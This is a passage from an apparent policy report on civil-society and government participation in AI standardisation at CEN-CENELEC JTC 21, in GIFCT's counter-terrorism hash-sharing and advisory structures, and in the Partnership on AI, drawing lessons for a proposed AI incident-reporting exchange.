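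SBS and ETUC also persuaded JTC 21 to set up a task group on inclusiveness in January 2023. The group meets monthly and reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which explains the committees' work to outsiders and has about 500 subscribers. In March 2025 the group surveyed the committee's experts on whom they represented and then proposed ways to widen participation. SBS and ETUC thus used their right to speak to get a standing item on the committee's agenda, which is more than the ITU got from its day at the MOSAIC meeting.

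The Commission is also an observer. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as "European Counsellors". They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they neither vote nor write text. The drafters still have good reason to listen to them, because the Commission decides after the vote whether to cite the standard, and an uncited standard gives companies no presumption of conformity.

### One clause from proposal to law

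In a hypothetical example of where an Annex III organisation can act, ETUC proposes that the standard on bias require makers of hiring software to measure how often their product rejects applicants in each age group.

ETUC's first chance to influence a standard comes before the text is settled. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides by Davenport, the convenor of Working Group 3, outlines the standard and marks the entry for measures of bias "help welcomed". The convenor invites outsiders to ask their national body to nominate them, or to send him suggestions and papers. ETUC can go further and send an expert to argue for the clause, and it should have finished wording ready. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call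 for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can set the initial terms.

The wording must also suit the Commission's later review. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce the tests. Requirements should concern the product and its properties, not the company's competence or resources. "The software must treat older people fairly" would probably fail. A rule requiring the maker to report rejection rates for applicants under 30, from 30 to 49 and over 50, using a named test, would be more likely to pass. A rule requiring the maker to employ someone trained in labour law would probably also fail, even if it were useful.

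If the working group agrees to the clause, the national bodies form their positions. Each has a "mirror committee", a national group that follows JTC 21 and decides how the country will vote. As a European organisation, ETUC has no seat on these committees, but a union in France or Germany can apply to join its own country's. The proposal could still fail at this stage, so ETUC needs allies in several capitals before the text reaches the committees.

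The draft then goes to public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained in December that anyone in a CEN-CENELEC member country can comment, even if they don't belong to the national standards body. Unions in ten countries could each submit the age-group clause with local evidence. This is the most open stage, but most of the structure is in place by then, and comments that would require restructuring are harder to accept.

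JTC 21 next meets to resolve the comments. The calendar it presented in Copenhagen in late 2025 sets strict time limits for these phases. This should help end the delays, but it favours participants who can attend every meeting at short notice. If a vendor's expert proposes weakening "must report" to "should consider reporting", ETUC's expert has to attend that week's meeting to object.

Only national bodies take part in the formal vote. ETUC can lobby them but can no longer expect changes to the text. If they approve a version without the age groups, CEN-CENELEC ratifies it and sends it to the Commission, which consults the Annex III organisations at various steps. ETUC can then argue that the standard leaves a gap in the Act's protection against discrimination. The Commission is not allowed to rewrite the technical content, but it can refuse to cite the standard.

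After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can still formally object that it does not meet the law's requirements. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. ETUC can't start this procedure, but it could ask a friendly government to do so.

ETUC therefore has the best opportunities to influence a standard at the start, when the working group needs text, and at the end, when the Commission needs reasons to accept or reject the result. In between, the national bodies decide, so the membership of their mirror committees matters most.

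### Counts of who takes part

Before the AI Act became law, *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, collected experts' views on civil-society participation. It warned that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to decide questions about fundamental rights. JTC 21 was then less than two years old, and its inclusiveness group had existed for about two months.

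Corporate Europe Observatory tried to measure participation in JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a membership list, so the researchers searched LinkedIn for people who claimed to be involved or whom others described as involved. They added a few names from other sources, such as speakers' profiles, for a total of 143 people.

| Group | People found | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
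| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, while most European companies had only one.

The count is useful but incomplete. The Commission told the researchers that more than 200 experts took part, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number above 300. On a committee of 300, the business share would be 26 per cent if the 78 people counted from corporations and consultancies were the only ones from business, and 78 per cent if all the missing experts were too. The researchers saw no reason to suspect a bias in who describes their work online. That seems too confident, since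 consultants use LinkedIn to find clients and so have more reason than civil servants to mention a standards committee.

By contrast, the European Commission says the task group's own survey shows that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But outsiders cannot access the platform that holds the results, and the Commission's reply does not give the number of respondents or define "independents", which might include a self-employed consultant with a large vendor as a client. Neither count can establish who is in the majority. CEN-CENELEC could resolve the question by publishing the number of experts by type of employer, without naming anyone.

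The figures for the national committees are better evidence because they come from lists that the national bodies publish, though only a few countries publish them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two of the 89 members of Britain's AI committee came from civil society. In France, civil society made up 4 per cent of the committee and industry more than half. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. These committees decide how their countries vote, so the imbalance in them matters more than the one in JTC 21 itself.

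Membership figures also overstate how many people do the work. An officer in one national committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the subject and at most five wrote the standards. A single civil-society expert with enough time could therefore have a lot of influence, as could a well-prepared vendor employee, but vendors can afford to send more people.

Some people in business share the concern. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports an imbalance of participation and influence in the committees. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and one of his co-authors works for an institute of the investment firm General Catalyst. The three worry mainly that the cost of following the standards will keep start-ups out of the market. They and the campaigners want different outcomes, but both think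 the largest companies have too much influence over the drafting.

### One company, several countries

A multinational with offices in several EU countries can join the standards body in each of them. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an expert who saw people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions. The expert then realised that "they all have the same line manager." In JTC 21 meetings, participants hear a speaker's name and country but not their employer.

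ISO/IEC committees may limit how many experts each national body sends to a working group, but this would do little to stop a company from sending one person through each of seven national bodies. A limit per corporate group would work better. It would require the committee to record each expert's employer and consultants to name the client paying them to attend.

Microsoft officers regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules require them to present the position their national committee has agreed, so they cannot simply vote for the company. But a committed leader can have subtler influence by explaining a position well, choosing when to ask for clarification, and speaking with authority in the national committee beforehand. Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November.

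### The cost of taking part

National bodies usually charge a membership fee, and experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Neither expense is a serious obstacle for a large vendor. Staff time is the greater burden. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting all the feedback while taking an active part in meetings was a full-time job.

At an illustrative €90,000 a year per specialist, ETUC's average grant would pay for four people to cover every standard the unions care about. JTC 21 alone had several dozen pieces of work under way in autumn 2024. Camille Dornier, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that following SC 42 as well would roughly double the effort. ETUC and SBS have category A liaison status at SC 42, but ANEC and ECOS are not on its liaison list.

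A Commission evaluation from June 2025 concluded that EU funding mostly offsets the Annex III organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory reports that it is often insufficient. These findings could both be true if the grants cover the meetings these organisations attend but are too small to let them attend the others. Groups such as 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit also take part in JTC 21 without Annex III status. They have no similar regular grant, though the Commission has funded some activities to help civil society and small firms participate.

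Newcomers also need time to learn the procedures. One person from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents, on a committee where some members had twenty years' experience of standards work. A company can pair a new expert with an experienced colleague, but a small organisation usually has no such colleague. It might do better to share one experienced specialist with several similar groups than to send a beginner to each committee.

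Secrecy makes participation even harder for groups without in-house experts. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies cooperating in the work. ETUC's expert could break that rule by sending the draft clause to a professor outside the committee to check whether the age-group test was statistically sound. A vendor has statisticians on its staff and can register one as an expert. The code of conduct also protects participants' identities and affiliations, and one source from a non-profit thought it ruled out even discussing who was on the committee.

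### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest case of an observer changing JTC 21's work concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. European committees often adopt international standards, and by agreement with ISO and IEC they give priority to those that suit European needs. By June 2025, CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI, most of them from ISO/IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). If JTC 21 had adopted 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management, companies already using it would have had little left to do.

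An expert who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies pushed for this. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 at SC 42 and was also the editor for the subject at JTC 21. But 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act regulates products. "Risk" in 42001 also means risk to the organisation, including its profits, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

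The difference could affect whether a company launches a product. Suppose a test shows that a hiring program rejects suitable applicants over 50 unusually often, and fixing it would delay the launch by three months. Under the first meaning, the company could weigh the harm to applicants against its lost sales and decide to launch. Under the second, lost sales are not a risk the standard is meant to reduce.

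The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the EU AI Act's quality-management requirement because of its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system. JTC 21 started its own project, going through the international text line by line and changing what did not fit. The dispute delayed the start of that project by more than a year.

Experts inside the committee also found the standard badly aligned, so the Commission did not win alone. Its objection carried special weight because it could refuse to cite the finished standard, a power that a consumer group making the same argument about risk would not have had. The civil-society experts interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory said they were making a positive difference in the working groups. The published account includes no specific clause that they changed, though this would be hard for them to prove because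 the drafts are closed.

The episode also shows what organisations lose by being absent from the international committee. According to the same expert, nobody at SC 42 had challenged its definition of risk until the AI Act exposed the problem. More than a third of the standards under development at JTC 21 were very similar to ISO/IEC texts, so an organisation that takes part only in Europe often starts with wording that others have already negotiated.

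### The request for names and minutes

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered in August that it did not hold them. CEN-CENELEC's platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that person, so even the Commission's observers cannot look up an expert's employer there.

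The group complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group relied partly on a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgment doesn't cover drafts, minutes and experts' contributions. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from their texts.

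Because of this legal distinction, the public gains a right to read a standard only after the committee has finished it and the national bodies have voted. Before then, anyone can comment on the draft during the public enquiry, but they cannot learn from the enquiry who wrote the draft or what the drafters rejected.

The complainants also wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused, arguing that AI companies would be unable to take part and the committee would lose expertise it needs. This is a good objection to excluding people with a conflict, but not to making them disclose it. Disclosure is all a patients' group or a union would need to judge an argument from a vendor's consultant.

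In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC said they had gone beyond their usual practice to inform the public about the AI standards, citing the committee's website, its LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, had also published a progress chart in autumn 2024, which he called highly unusual for such a committee. These steps make the work easier to follow, but they don't show whose proposals succeed. The Commission had earlier acknowledged that industry was still the majority, but maintained that civil society was clearly better represented than in other areas of product safety.

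Regular supervision may not show it either. The European standards organisations must report to the Commission every year on how they include different interests. CEN gathered much of the data for its 2025 report through an online survey of its own members, the national standards bodies. These bodies have the fewest civil-society participants in the published lists, and they have little reason to look for the problem.

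The inquiry was still open in May 2026. The Ombudsman thanked the Commission for its detailed answers and asked for a meeting (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

### Late standards

The Commission first requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, what each standard covered, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission issued an amended request later that year, and JTC 21 adopted the stricter schedule it set. By February 2026, the Official Journal had not cited any harmonised standards for the AI Act.

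Despite its influence over the content of the standards, the Commission could not make the committee work faster. It has urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays and is considering other ways to help companies comply. The AI Act allows it to write "common specifications" itself if the standards are inadequate, but in February 2026 it did not plan to do so before seeing the finished standards. It was more inclined to fill the gap with guidance.

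Guidance would move some decisions away from the committee where ETUC and ANEC have spent years building their positions. They would have to make their case again to Commission officials, without a working group to lead or a right to comment on drafts. But no national delegation could vote their clause down, and EU law on public access to documents would apply to whatever the officials wrote.

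## The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

The committees at ISO/IEC and in Europe write standards but do not collect incident reports. The closest precedent for a company-run incident exchange with outside advisers is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to keep terrorists and violent extremists from exploiting their platforms. Senior staff from the four companies ran it at first, according to GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*. The companies strengthened it after a gunman murdered 51 Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, and it became an independent non-profit in 2020.

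Much of this applies to AI. Competitors exchange warnings through a body they control, small companies depend on what the large ones share, and some of the material is too dangerous to publish. Governments want to be involved in the exchange because they have to respond to attacks, and they also regulate the companies.

GIFCT differs from AI incident reporting in three ways. A GIFCT member reports what somebody else posted, so it has less to hide than an AI company reporting on its own agent. Software can recognise a copy of a terrorist video, but an escaped agent leaves no single file to match. An error at GIFCT can also lead several platforms to remove lawful speech at once, a danger AI incident reports mostly do not pose.

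### The hash database

A hash is a string of numbers and letters that software calculates from a file to identify it. When a GIFCT member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to a shared database. Other members look for the same hash on their own platforms, and each decides whether to remove what it finds. The database holds no videos, so companies can warn each other without passing on illegal material.

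*Human Rights Assessment*, by Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021), is the fullest outside account of the database. GIFCT paid BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on their social impact, to write it, but BSR kept editorial control. The assessment found that a few large companies supplied most of the hashes. Those companies used the database as a source of tips, while smaller members removed much more content because of it. Any member could dispute a hash, but only the company that had added it could remove it.

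Suppose an armed group films its attack on a village, and a human rights organisation posts the footage as evidence. One platform mistakes the post for propaganda, deletes it and adds the video's hash to the GIFCT database. A second platform finds the same file and deletes it too, and a prosecutor who needs the video two years later can't find a copy. An outside adviser looking through the database could not spot the mistake, because the entry would be only a string of characters. Allison-Hope and colleagues did not identify a real case of wrongful removal caused by the database, but they noted that GIFCT itself would probably be unable to see one.

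Nearly everyone Allison-Hope and colleagues consulted wanted an independent review of GIFCT's hash database, but it would be difficult to carry out. Each company could keep the files behind its hashes for reviewers to inspect, or GIFCT could store all of them, but many countries ban hosting terrorist content, and a central store would attract attackers. Allison-Hope and colleagues thought the most practical short-term option was for reviewers to compare the hashes with a separate collection of known terrorist material. This would confirm the hashes that matched, but reviewers would learn nothing about the rest, which is where any mistakes would be.

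An AI incident exchange can avoid this problem if its members keep the evidence behind each report from the start, as the SAFE draft would require, and its rules let an independent reviewer inspect a sample.

### The incident protocol

GIFCT set up the Content Incident Protocol in 2019 to deal with attacks in progress. When a real attack produces footage that may spread online, such as the attacker's live stream, GIFCT alerts its members so that they can quickly assess the material and act on it. By mid-2021, GIFCT had considered more than 100 possible incidents and declared two.

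Companies also worked together on some incidents below the threshold, but outsiders knew much less about these. According to *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen* (Rasmussen, 2021), written by GIFCT's first executive director, GIFCT published information and figures whenever it activated the protocol, and reviewed its response afterwards. This covered fewer than 2 per cent of the possible incidents, although Rasmussen wrote that GIFCT had begun to disclose more about the others.

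Allison-Hope and colleagues recommended publishing the number of proposed and approved incidents, with the reasons for each decision. The rejected proposals would probably be the most useful to outsiders, who could use them to check whether attacks in some countries received less attention than similar attacks elsewhere. Similarly, if an exchange for AI near misses describes only the incidents that cross its threshold, outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is too high.

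Governments valued the protocol more than anything else GIFCT did, but several people BSR consulted worried that they could not tell when or how governments contributed to it.

### The company board and its advisers

Companies hold every vote on GIFCT's operating board. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats, and the wider membership elects up to two more companies each year. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, Discord and Twitch won the elected seats for 2026, and Meta chairs the board. X (formerly Twitter) has left the board, although GIFCT's *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee* (2025), an October notice seeking new advisers, still listed Twitter as a board member.

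Outsiders sit on a separate Independent Advisory Committee. The table compares the committee's membership on three dates with the range of seats in its current terms of reference, which GIFCT (2026) posted in January.

| | June 2020 | March 2025 | August 2026 | Range in the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 to 8 |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Civil society, including academics | 12 | 10 | 10 | 12 to 15 |

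The European Commission's home affairs department and the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Executive Directorate have been the two intergovernmental members throughout. The 2026 rules require 60 per cent of members to come from outside government. The ten civil-society members listed in August made up 56 per cent of the 18, so the committee fell short of the requirement unless its chair and vice-chair count separately or the EU and UN bodies count as non-governmental.

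When a seat becomes free, the committee must advertise it within two weeks. Applicants send a CV, a letter and three references to the committee's own address. The committee recommends whom to appoint, and the board's chair communicates the board's endorsement. The rules do not cover a refusal by the board. Members serve up to three years. They elect their own chair, who may not represent a government or a member company, but the board also endorses that choice.

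Nine of the ten civil-society members in August 2026 sat as individuals, and the tenth represented a Singapore research school. Individual members keep their seats when they change jobs, which protects advisers whose employers come under pressure. But individual members cannot commit an organisation to anything or call on its lawyers and researchers, so GIFCT gets civil-society expertise without having to deal with civil-society organisations.

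### What the committee can do

Suppose the committee wants an independent audit of the hash database. It can adopt a recommendation by majority vote and should send its views at least two weeks before the board meets. Its chair sits on the board without a vote and can argue for the audit there. The board must then respond formally. In its *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (GIFCT, 2025), the committee accepted that the board may ignore its advice if it explains why. If the board rejected the audit as too expensive, the committee could repeat the recommendation in its next annual report but would have nobody to appeal to.

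The duty to respond is still worth having. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor Appia's planned advisory board has a published equivalent. A refusal with reasons also gives journalists and legislators something specific to question.

The committee's access to information is more limited. It receives summaries of the board's minutes and relevant board papers in advance, and GIFCT's staff answer its requests "to the extent it is possible". The rules do not mention the hashes or the files behind them. In its earlier rules, GIFCT (2021) promised civil-society members time with the operating board. Under the current rules, the board's chair or a representative instead attends the committee's quarterly meetings, where the governments are also present.

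Publication is less certain, because the rules do not expressly give the committee a right to publish anything itself. The committee may include dissenting views in its reports, and GIFCT has put the 2023 and 2024 reports on its website, along with a response from the board. In August 2026, the 2024 report was still the latest on the website.

A member who criticised GIFCT in public would also have to consider the code of conduct, which covers damage to GIFCT's "reputation and goodwill". Two-thirds of the committee can expel a member for conduct that makes the member's position untenable. On a committee of 18, that is 12 votes, so the eight governmental and intergovernmental members would need four votes from civil society to expel anyone. The threshold is reasonable protection, but a clause exempting honest criticism would be better.

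The committee also has financial ties to GIFCT, which pays the chair as a contractor, employs the secretariat, and covers non-governmental members' costs if they ask. Without this support, only well-funded groups could take part. GIFCT has rules to limit the influence of this money. Members should not normally seek its grants, and they must withdraw from discussions that affect their own or their employer's finances. An AI body could copy these rules but pay the chair from a fund that the companies cannot cut during the chair's term.

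### Working groups

GIFCT's working groups bring companies, governments, academics and civil-society groups together to develop guidance and tools. According to GIFCT (2020), there were six when the advisory committee first met in June 2020, and an outside organisation could join one without a committee seat. Representatives of the OECD and Microsoft together led the transparency group, which in June 2021 sent GIFCT recommendations on how to be more open (GIFCT, 2021). The published plans for an AI incident exchange do not offer any multilateral institution a comparable role.

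The committee's rules do not specify who chooses the topics. The committee can recommend changes to how the groups operate, but GIFCT seems to decide which groups exist. In 2024, GIFCT streamlined the groups, brought in more technology companies and directed the groups toward practical tools. These changes may have made the results more useful to members, but they probably made the groups less likely to take up questions that companies would prefer not to discuss.

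The rules also say that active committee members should stay out of the working groups, so that they do not judge their own work. An organisation that wants to take part in both must send two different people, which is easy for a government department but hard for a charity with one specialist. The rules are not quite consistent, because they also list contributing to working-group projects among members' duties.

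### The rights groups that declined to join

In February 2020, 18 human rights and civil liberties organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told the founding companies that they would not apply for seats on the new committee. In July, 16 groups wrote to Rasmussen, the new executive director, to say that their concerns remained. The Center for Democracy and Technology published both letters (CDT, 2020).

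The groups feared that their presence would be "window-dressing" for a system they considered dangerous. The companies had no common definition of terrorism. The groups had also seen no sign that GIFCT dealt with any violence except what it linked to Islamism, even though a white supremacist had carried out the attack that led to GIFCT's expansion. WITNESS (2020), which helps people use video to defend human rights, wrote that until recently the database had contained only content from groups classed as Islamist terrorists.

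The groups also objected to sitting on a committee with governments that might fund some of them and surveil or retaliate against others. They complained that governments had helped negotiate GIFCT's future while civil society had been "a barely consulted afterthought". They argued that being open only with the committee would not be enough, because GIFCT's work affected people everywhere.

Their absence changed the committee's makeup. The groups wrote that it consisted almost entirely of government officials and academics. That was somewhat exaggerated, but governments, intergovernmental bodies and universities held 15 of the 21 original seats. The current rules no longer allow academics to outnumber other civil-society members.

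Some of the groups joined working groups anyway, because they thought GIFCT was becoming too important to ignore. This was a sensible compromise, because they could contribute to a particular document without appearing to endorse GIFCT as a whole and were still free to criticise it. Civil-society groups in AI bodies have faced a similar choice.

The letters also demanded a public, independent assessment of the risks to human rights, an outside audit of the content behind the hashes, and more public information about the database. GIFCT met the first demand within 17 months. Rasmussen said the idea for the assessment came from several sources, including people on the committee and in the working groups, so the groups that stayed away were not its only source, though they had made the demand in writing before the committee existed.

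### BSR's recommendations and their results

BSR worked from December 2020 to May 2021 and consulted about 40 people and organisations outside the member companies. It made 47 recommendations. Rasmussen sorted them into steps GIFCT had already begun, promises for the next six to 12 months, and matters for later. The table compares some of his answers with GIFCT's later rules, reports and membership lists.

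| Recommendation | GIFCT's answer in July 2021 | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The board formally answers the committee's advice | Within 6 to 12 months | In the rules |
| The committee publishes a yearly statement | Within 6 to 12 months | Reports for 2023 and 2024 are online |
| The board and committee publish their minutes | Summaries within 6 to 12 months | The rules require only that the two bodies exchange summaries |
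| Governments come from more parts of the world | Consider within 6 to 12 months | Ghana and Japan have left, and no government from Africa, Asia or Latin America is on the committee |
| Outsiders review the hash database | Investigate later | Neither the 2024 report nor the 2026 rules mention a review |
| GIFCT considers a board with non-company members | Review in two years | Companies still hold every vote |

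GIFCT most readily adopted measures that helped advisers be heard, and postponed those that would have given outsiders access to the database or a share in decisions. Some of the delay had practical causes, since auditing the database raised legal problems, but publishing the board's minutes would have been much easier.

The proposal for a mixed board divided the people BSR interviewed. Supporters expected civil-society groups to be more committed if they shared in decisions. Opponents feared that the companies would capture those groups, and preferred a stronger advisory committee. Others wanted GIFCT to remain an organisation "by industry, for industry". Views differed within civil society and within industry, as well as between the two.

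Allison-Hope and colleagues favored gradual change. They thought a board of only the four founders could not last, and suggested considering one with half the votes for companies and half for civil society and academics. They defined a "multi-stakeholder initiative" as one in which no single group has a majority of the votes. GIFCT calls itself multi-stakeholder but did not meet this definition in 2021, and still does not. The new bylaws opened the board to companies other than the founders, which helps smaller platforms but gives the public no vote.

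GIFCT also promised in 2021 to broaden the database's categories beyond organisations on the UN's terrorism lists, partly to reduce the focus on Islamist groups. In March 2025, the advisory committee was still suggesting that GIFCT reconsider the database's scope "beyond UN terrorist listings", so the change may have been limited in practice.

### Pressure from government observers

At GIFCT, rights groups worried about observers' influence on the companies, whereas observers in an industry body usually have to worry about the companies' influence on them.

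Suppose a government wants to suppress a lawful video of a protest. A court order would normally apply only in that country, and the protesters could challenge it. An official might instead suggest to a platform that the video breaks the platform's own rules against supporting extremism. The company expects new regulation and wants to stay on good terms with the government, so it removes the video worldwide and adds its hash to the database. Other platforms then delete their copies. The protesters can complain to each company, but they have no government decision to challenge in court.

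A seat on the committee gives an official regular contact with the companies, but not the power to do this. The companies also have an incentive to cooperate. When BSR made its assessment, the EU was completing a law that would require platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour, and the Commission's home affairs department was already on the committee.

GIFCT does not let governments add hashes themselves or form a majority on the committee, and it requires them to belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have promised to protect human rights online. All committee members must tell their colleagues the outcome of private contacts with GIFCT or its board that affect the committee's work, which makes quiet lobbying harder.

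These rules leave some gaps. An official cannot add a hash but can still ask a company to add one. The duty to report private contacts covers GIFCT and its board, but does not clearly cover the other member companies. The committee also meets under the Chatham House Rule, so a rights advocate who heard a government ask for too much could describe the request publicly but not name the government.

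Allison-Hope and colleagues proposed a stronger check, in which reviewers would decide whether content recommended by a government fit the database's categories. If they accepted it, the hash would carry a label naming that government. GIFCT would also publish how many requests each government had made and whether GIFCT had accepted them. Rasmussen confirmed that governments could not add to the database directly but did not mention the labels or the figures. BSR also wanted governments to have no seat on the operating board and no role in overseeing the database.

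There is still a good case for keeping governments on the committee. Most of the people BSR consulted wanted more dialogue with governments, and some noted that officials already have other ways to reach companies, such as the police units that refer content to platforms. Removing governments from GIFCT would leave those channels open and end a discussion that civil society can at least hear. The labels would be more useful than exclusion, as long as companies applied them to requests from every channel.

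An AI incident exchange would need a similar record, though for different requests. A government observer might ask a company to delay a warning about a software flaw that the government's intelligence service was using, or to describe an embarrassing incident at a ministry only vaguely. If the exchange logged such requests and published yearly totals for each government, which it could do without revealing the flaw, officials would have a reason to make only requests they could defend.

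### Closer to the companies

In its 2023 report, the advisory committee made 31 recommendations. It credited GIFCT with progress on many of them, including extending its incident response beyond the United States. For 2025, it chose three priorities: increasing GIFCT's value to members and recruiting more of them, improving members' tools, and identifying new threats. It planned to brief the companies on threats every quarter, answer their questions, and ask GIFCT and the board how useful the briefings were.

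Fewer recommendations may get more attention, and companies may listen more closely to advisers who help them. But the committee is also supposed to assess how well GIFCT and its members perform, which is harder for advisers who depend on those companies' approval of their briefings. None of the three priorities concerned an independent review of the database. The committee insisted that it would stay independent, and nothing in its report suggests that the board forced the change. An AI body could reduce the conflict by having different people help companies and assess them.

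GIFCT had 32 member companies at the end of 2024, seven more than a year earlier. Many are subsidiaries of other companies, so the membership is less diverse than it appears. The new members are not the platforms with the most evidence of terrorist content. GIFCT's advisers acknowledged that higher-risk platforms may not want to join, and offered to name the companies GIFCT should approach first. The advisers can't make those companies join, and the governments on the committee could do so only by passing a law.

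## Civil-society groups in the Partnership on AI and the C2PA

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation refused to join GIFCT's advisory committee in 2020, but that October all three belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies how AI affects people and society. Some of the companies behind GIFCT had helped to found the Partnership, and non-profits hold half the seats on its board. Non-profits have much less formal power in the C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), which writes a technical standard for tracing images, video and audio. Yet the human-rights group WITNESS has led part of the C2PA's work since 2021, while another rights group, Access Now, left the Partnership after about a year because it thought the Partnership had too little effect on companies.

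### Half the board

The Partnership on AI began in 2016 with six company directors, one each from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and one shared by Google and DeepMind. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, six directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy joined them, and the bylaws require equal numbers from companies and non-profits. The Partnership later decided to expand the board to 18 and opened the company seats to firms other than the founders, as it announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*.

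If the original board decided by simple majority, the six companies could pass nothing without a non-profit vote. The non-profit directors are therefore more than observers, and they have a much larger share of the votes than outsiders have at CoSAI. The board approves the overall strategy and admits new partners, but its directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. This rule prevents a company director from softening a paper about the company's products and a non-profit director from using a vote to add a demand for a ban.

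Most non-profits in the Partnership have no board seat and take part as ordinary partners. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) also lists public institutions alongside the companies, including three UN bodies (UNICEF, the UN Development Programme and the UN Population Fund) and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. In 2020, more than half of the 100 or so members were non-profit, civic or rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Staff wrote the policy papers, and the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to one. A small group could therefore spend months on a paper without any public record of its contribution.

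### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, which campaigns for human rights in digital technology, wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It also warned that ethical principles were not enough without binding safeguards. Its hope was ambitious from the start because the Partnership could publish advice but had no obvious means of enforcing it.

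Access Now complained in its October 2020 resignation letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It said that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically, and that members disagreed so widely that the resulting papers were of little use to it. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and a complete ban on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and it rejected approaches based on ethics or managing risk. It preferred to spend its time on bans, which more governments were considering.

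The complaint about influence is more serious for the Partnership, although the letter contains no example of a company ignoring a request. The disagreement over bans would probably have arisen even if the Partnership had treated its non-profit members well. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, and a forum that seeks consensus was unlikely to tell them to stop selling it.

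Both companies had announced temporary halts to sales to American police that June, during the largest protests in the country. VentureBeat does not connect the halts with the Partnership. Public pressure seems to have achieved more on this subject than discussion among members, though Access Now wanted much more than a temporary halt.

### The Partnership's reply and its later record

Terah Lyons, who then ran the Partnership, told VentureBeat that its programmes were only two years old and that changing an industry's practice takes time. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake-detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She also thought its work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them. Her reply did little to answer the complaint, because joining a contest does not require a company to change a product, and outsiders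 could not check a claim about unnamed companies.

On facial recognition, Lyons said that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect. It had published an educational guide to the technology without taking a position on its use, but it had opposed using algorithms to assess defendants' risk before trial. Outsiders can't tell whether members' sales affected its choice of subjects.

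The Partnership has since produced more evidence that others can examine. Eighteen organisations that support its framework for synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound that AI has made or altered, have submitted case studies. The last round came from Google and two civil-society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa. This improves on 2020, when the companies were unnamed, but a company's account of its own practice cannot show whether it would have done the same without the framework. In its 2025 report, the Partnership lists guidance, research and a citation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but names no product that a member changed because of the Partnership's work.

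The Partnership also helped collect reports of AI incidents early on. It announced the AI Incident Database in November 2020, a month after Access Now resigned and almost six years before the SAFE draft.

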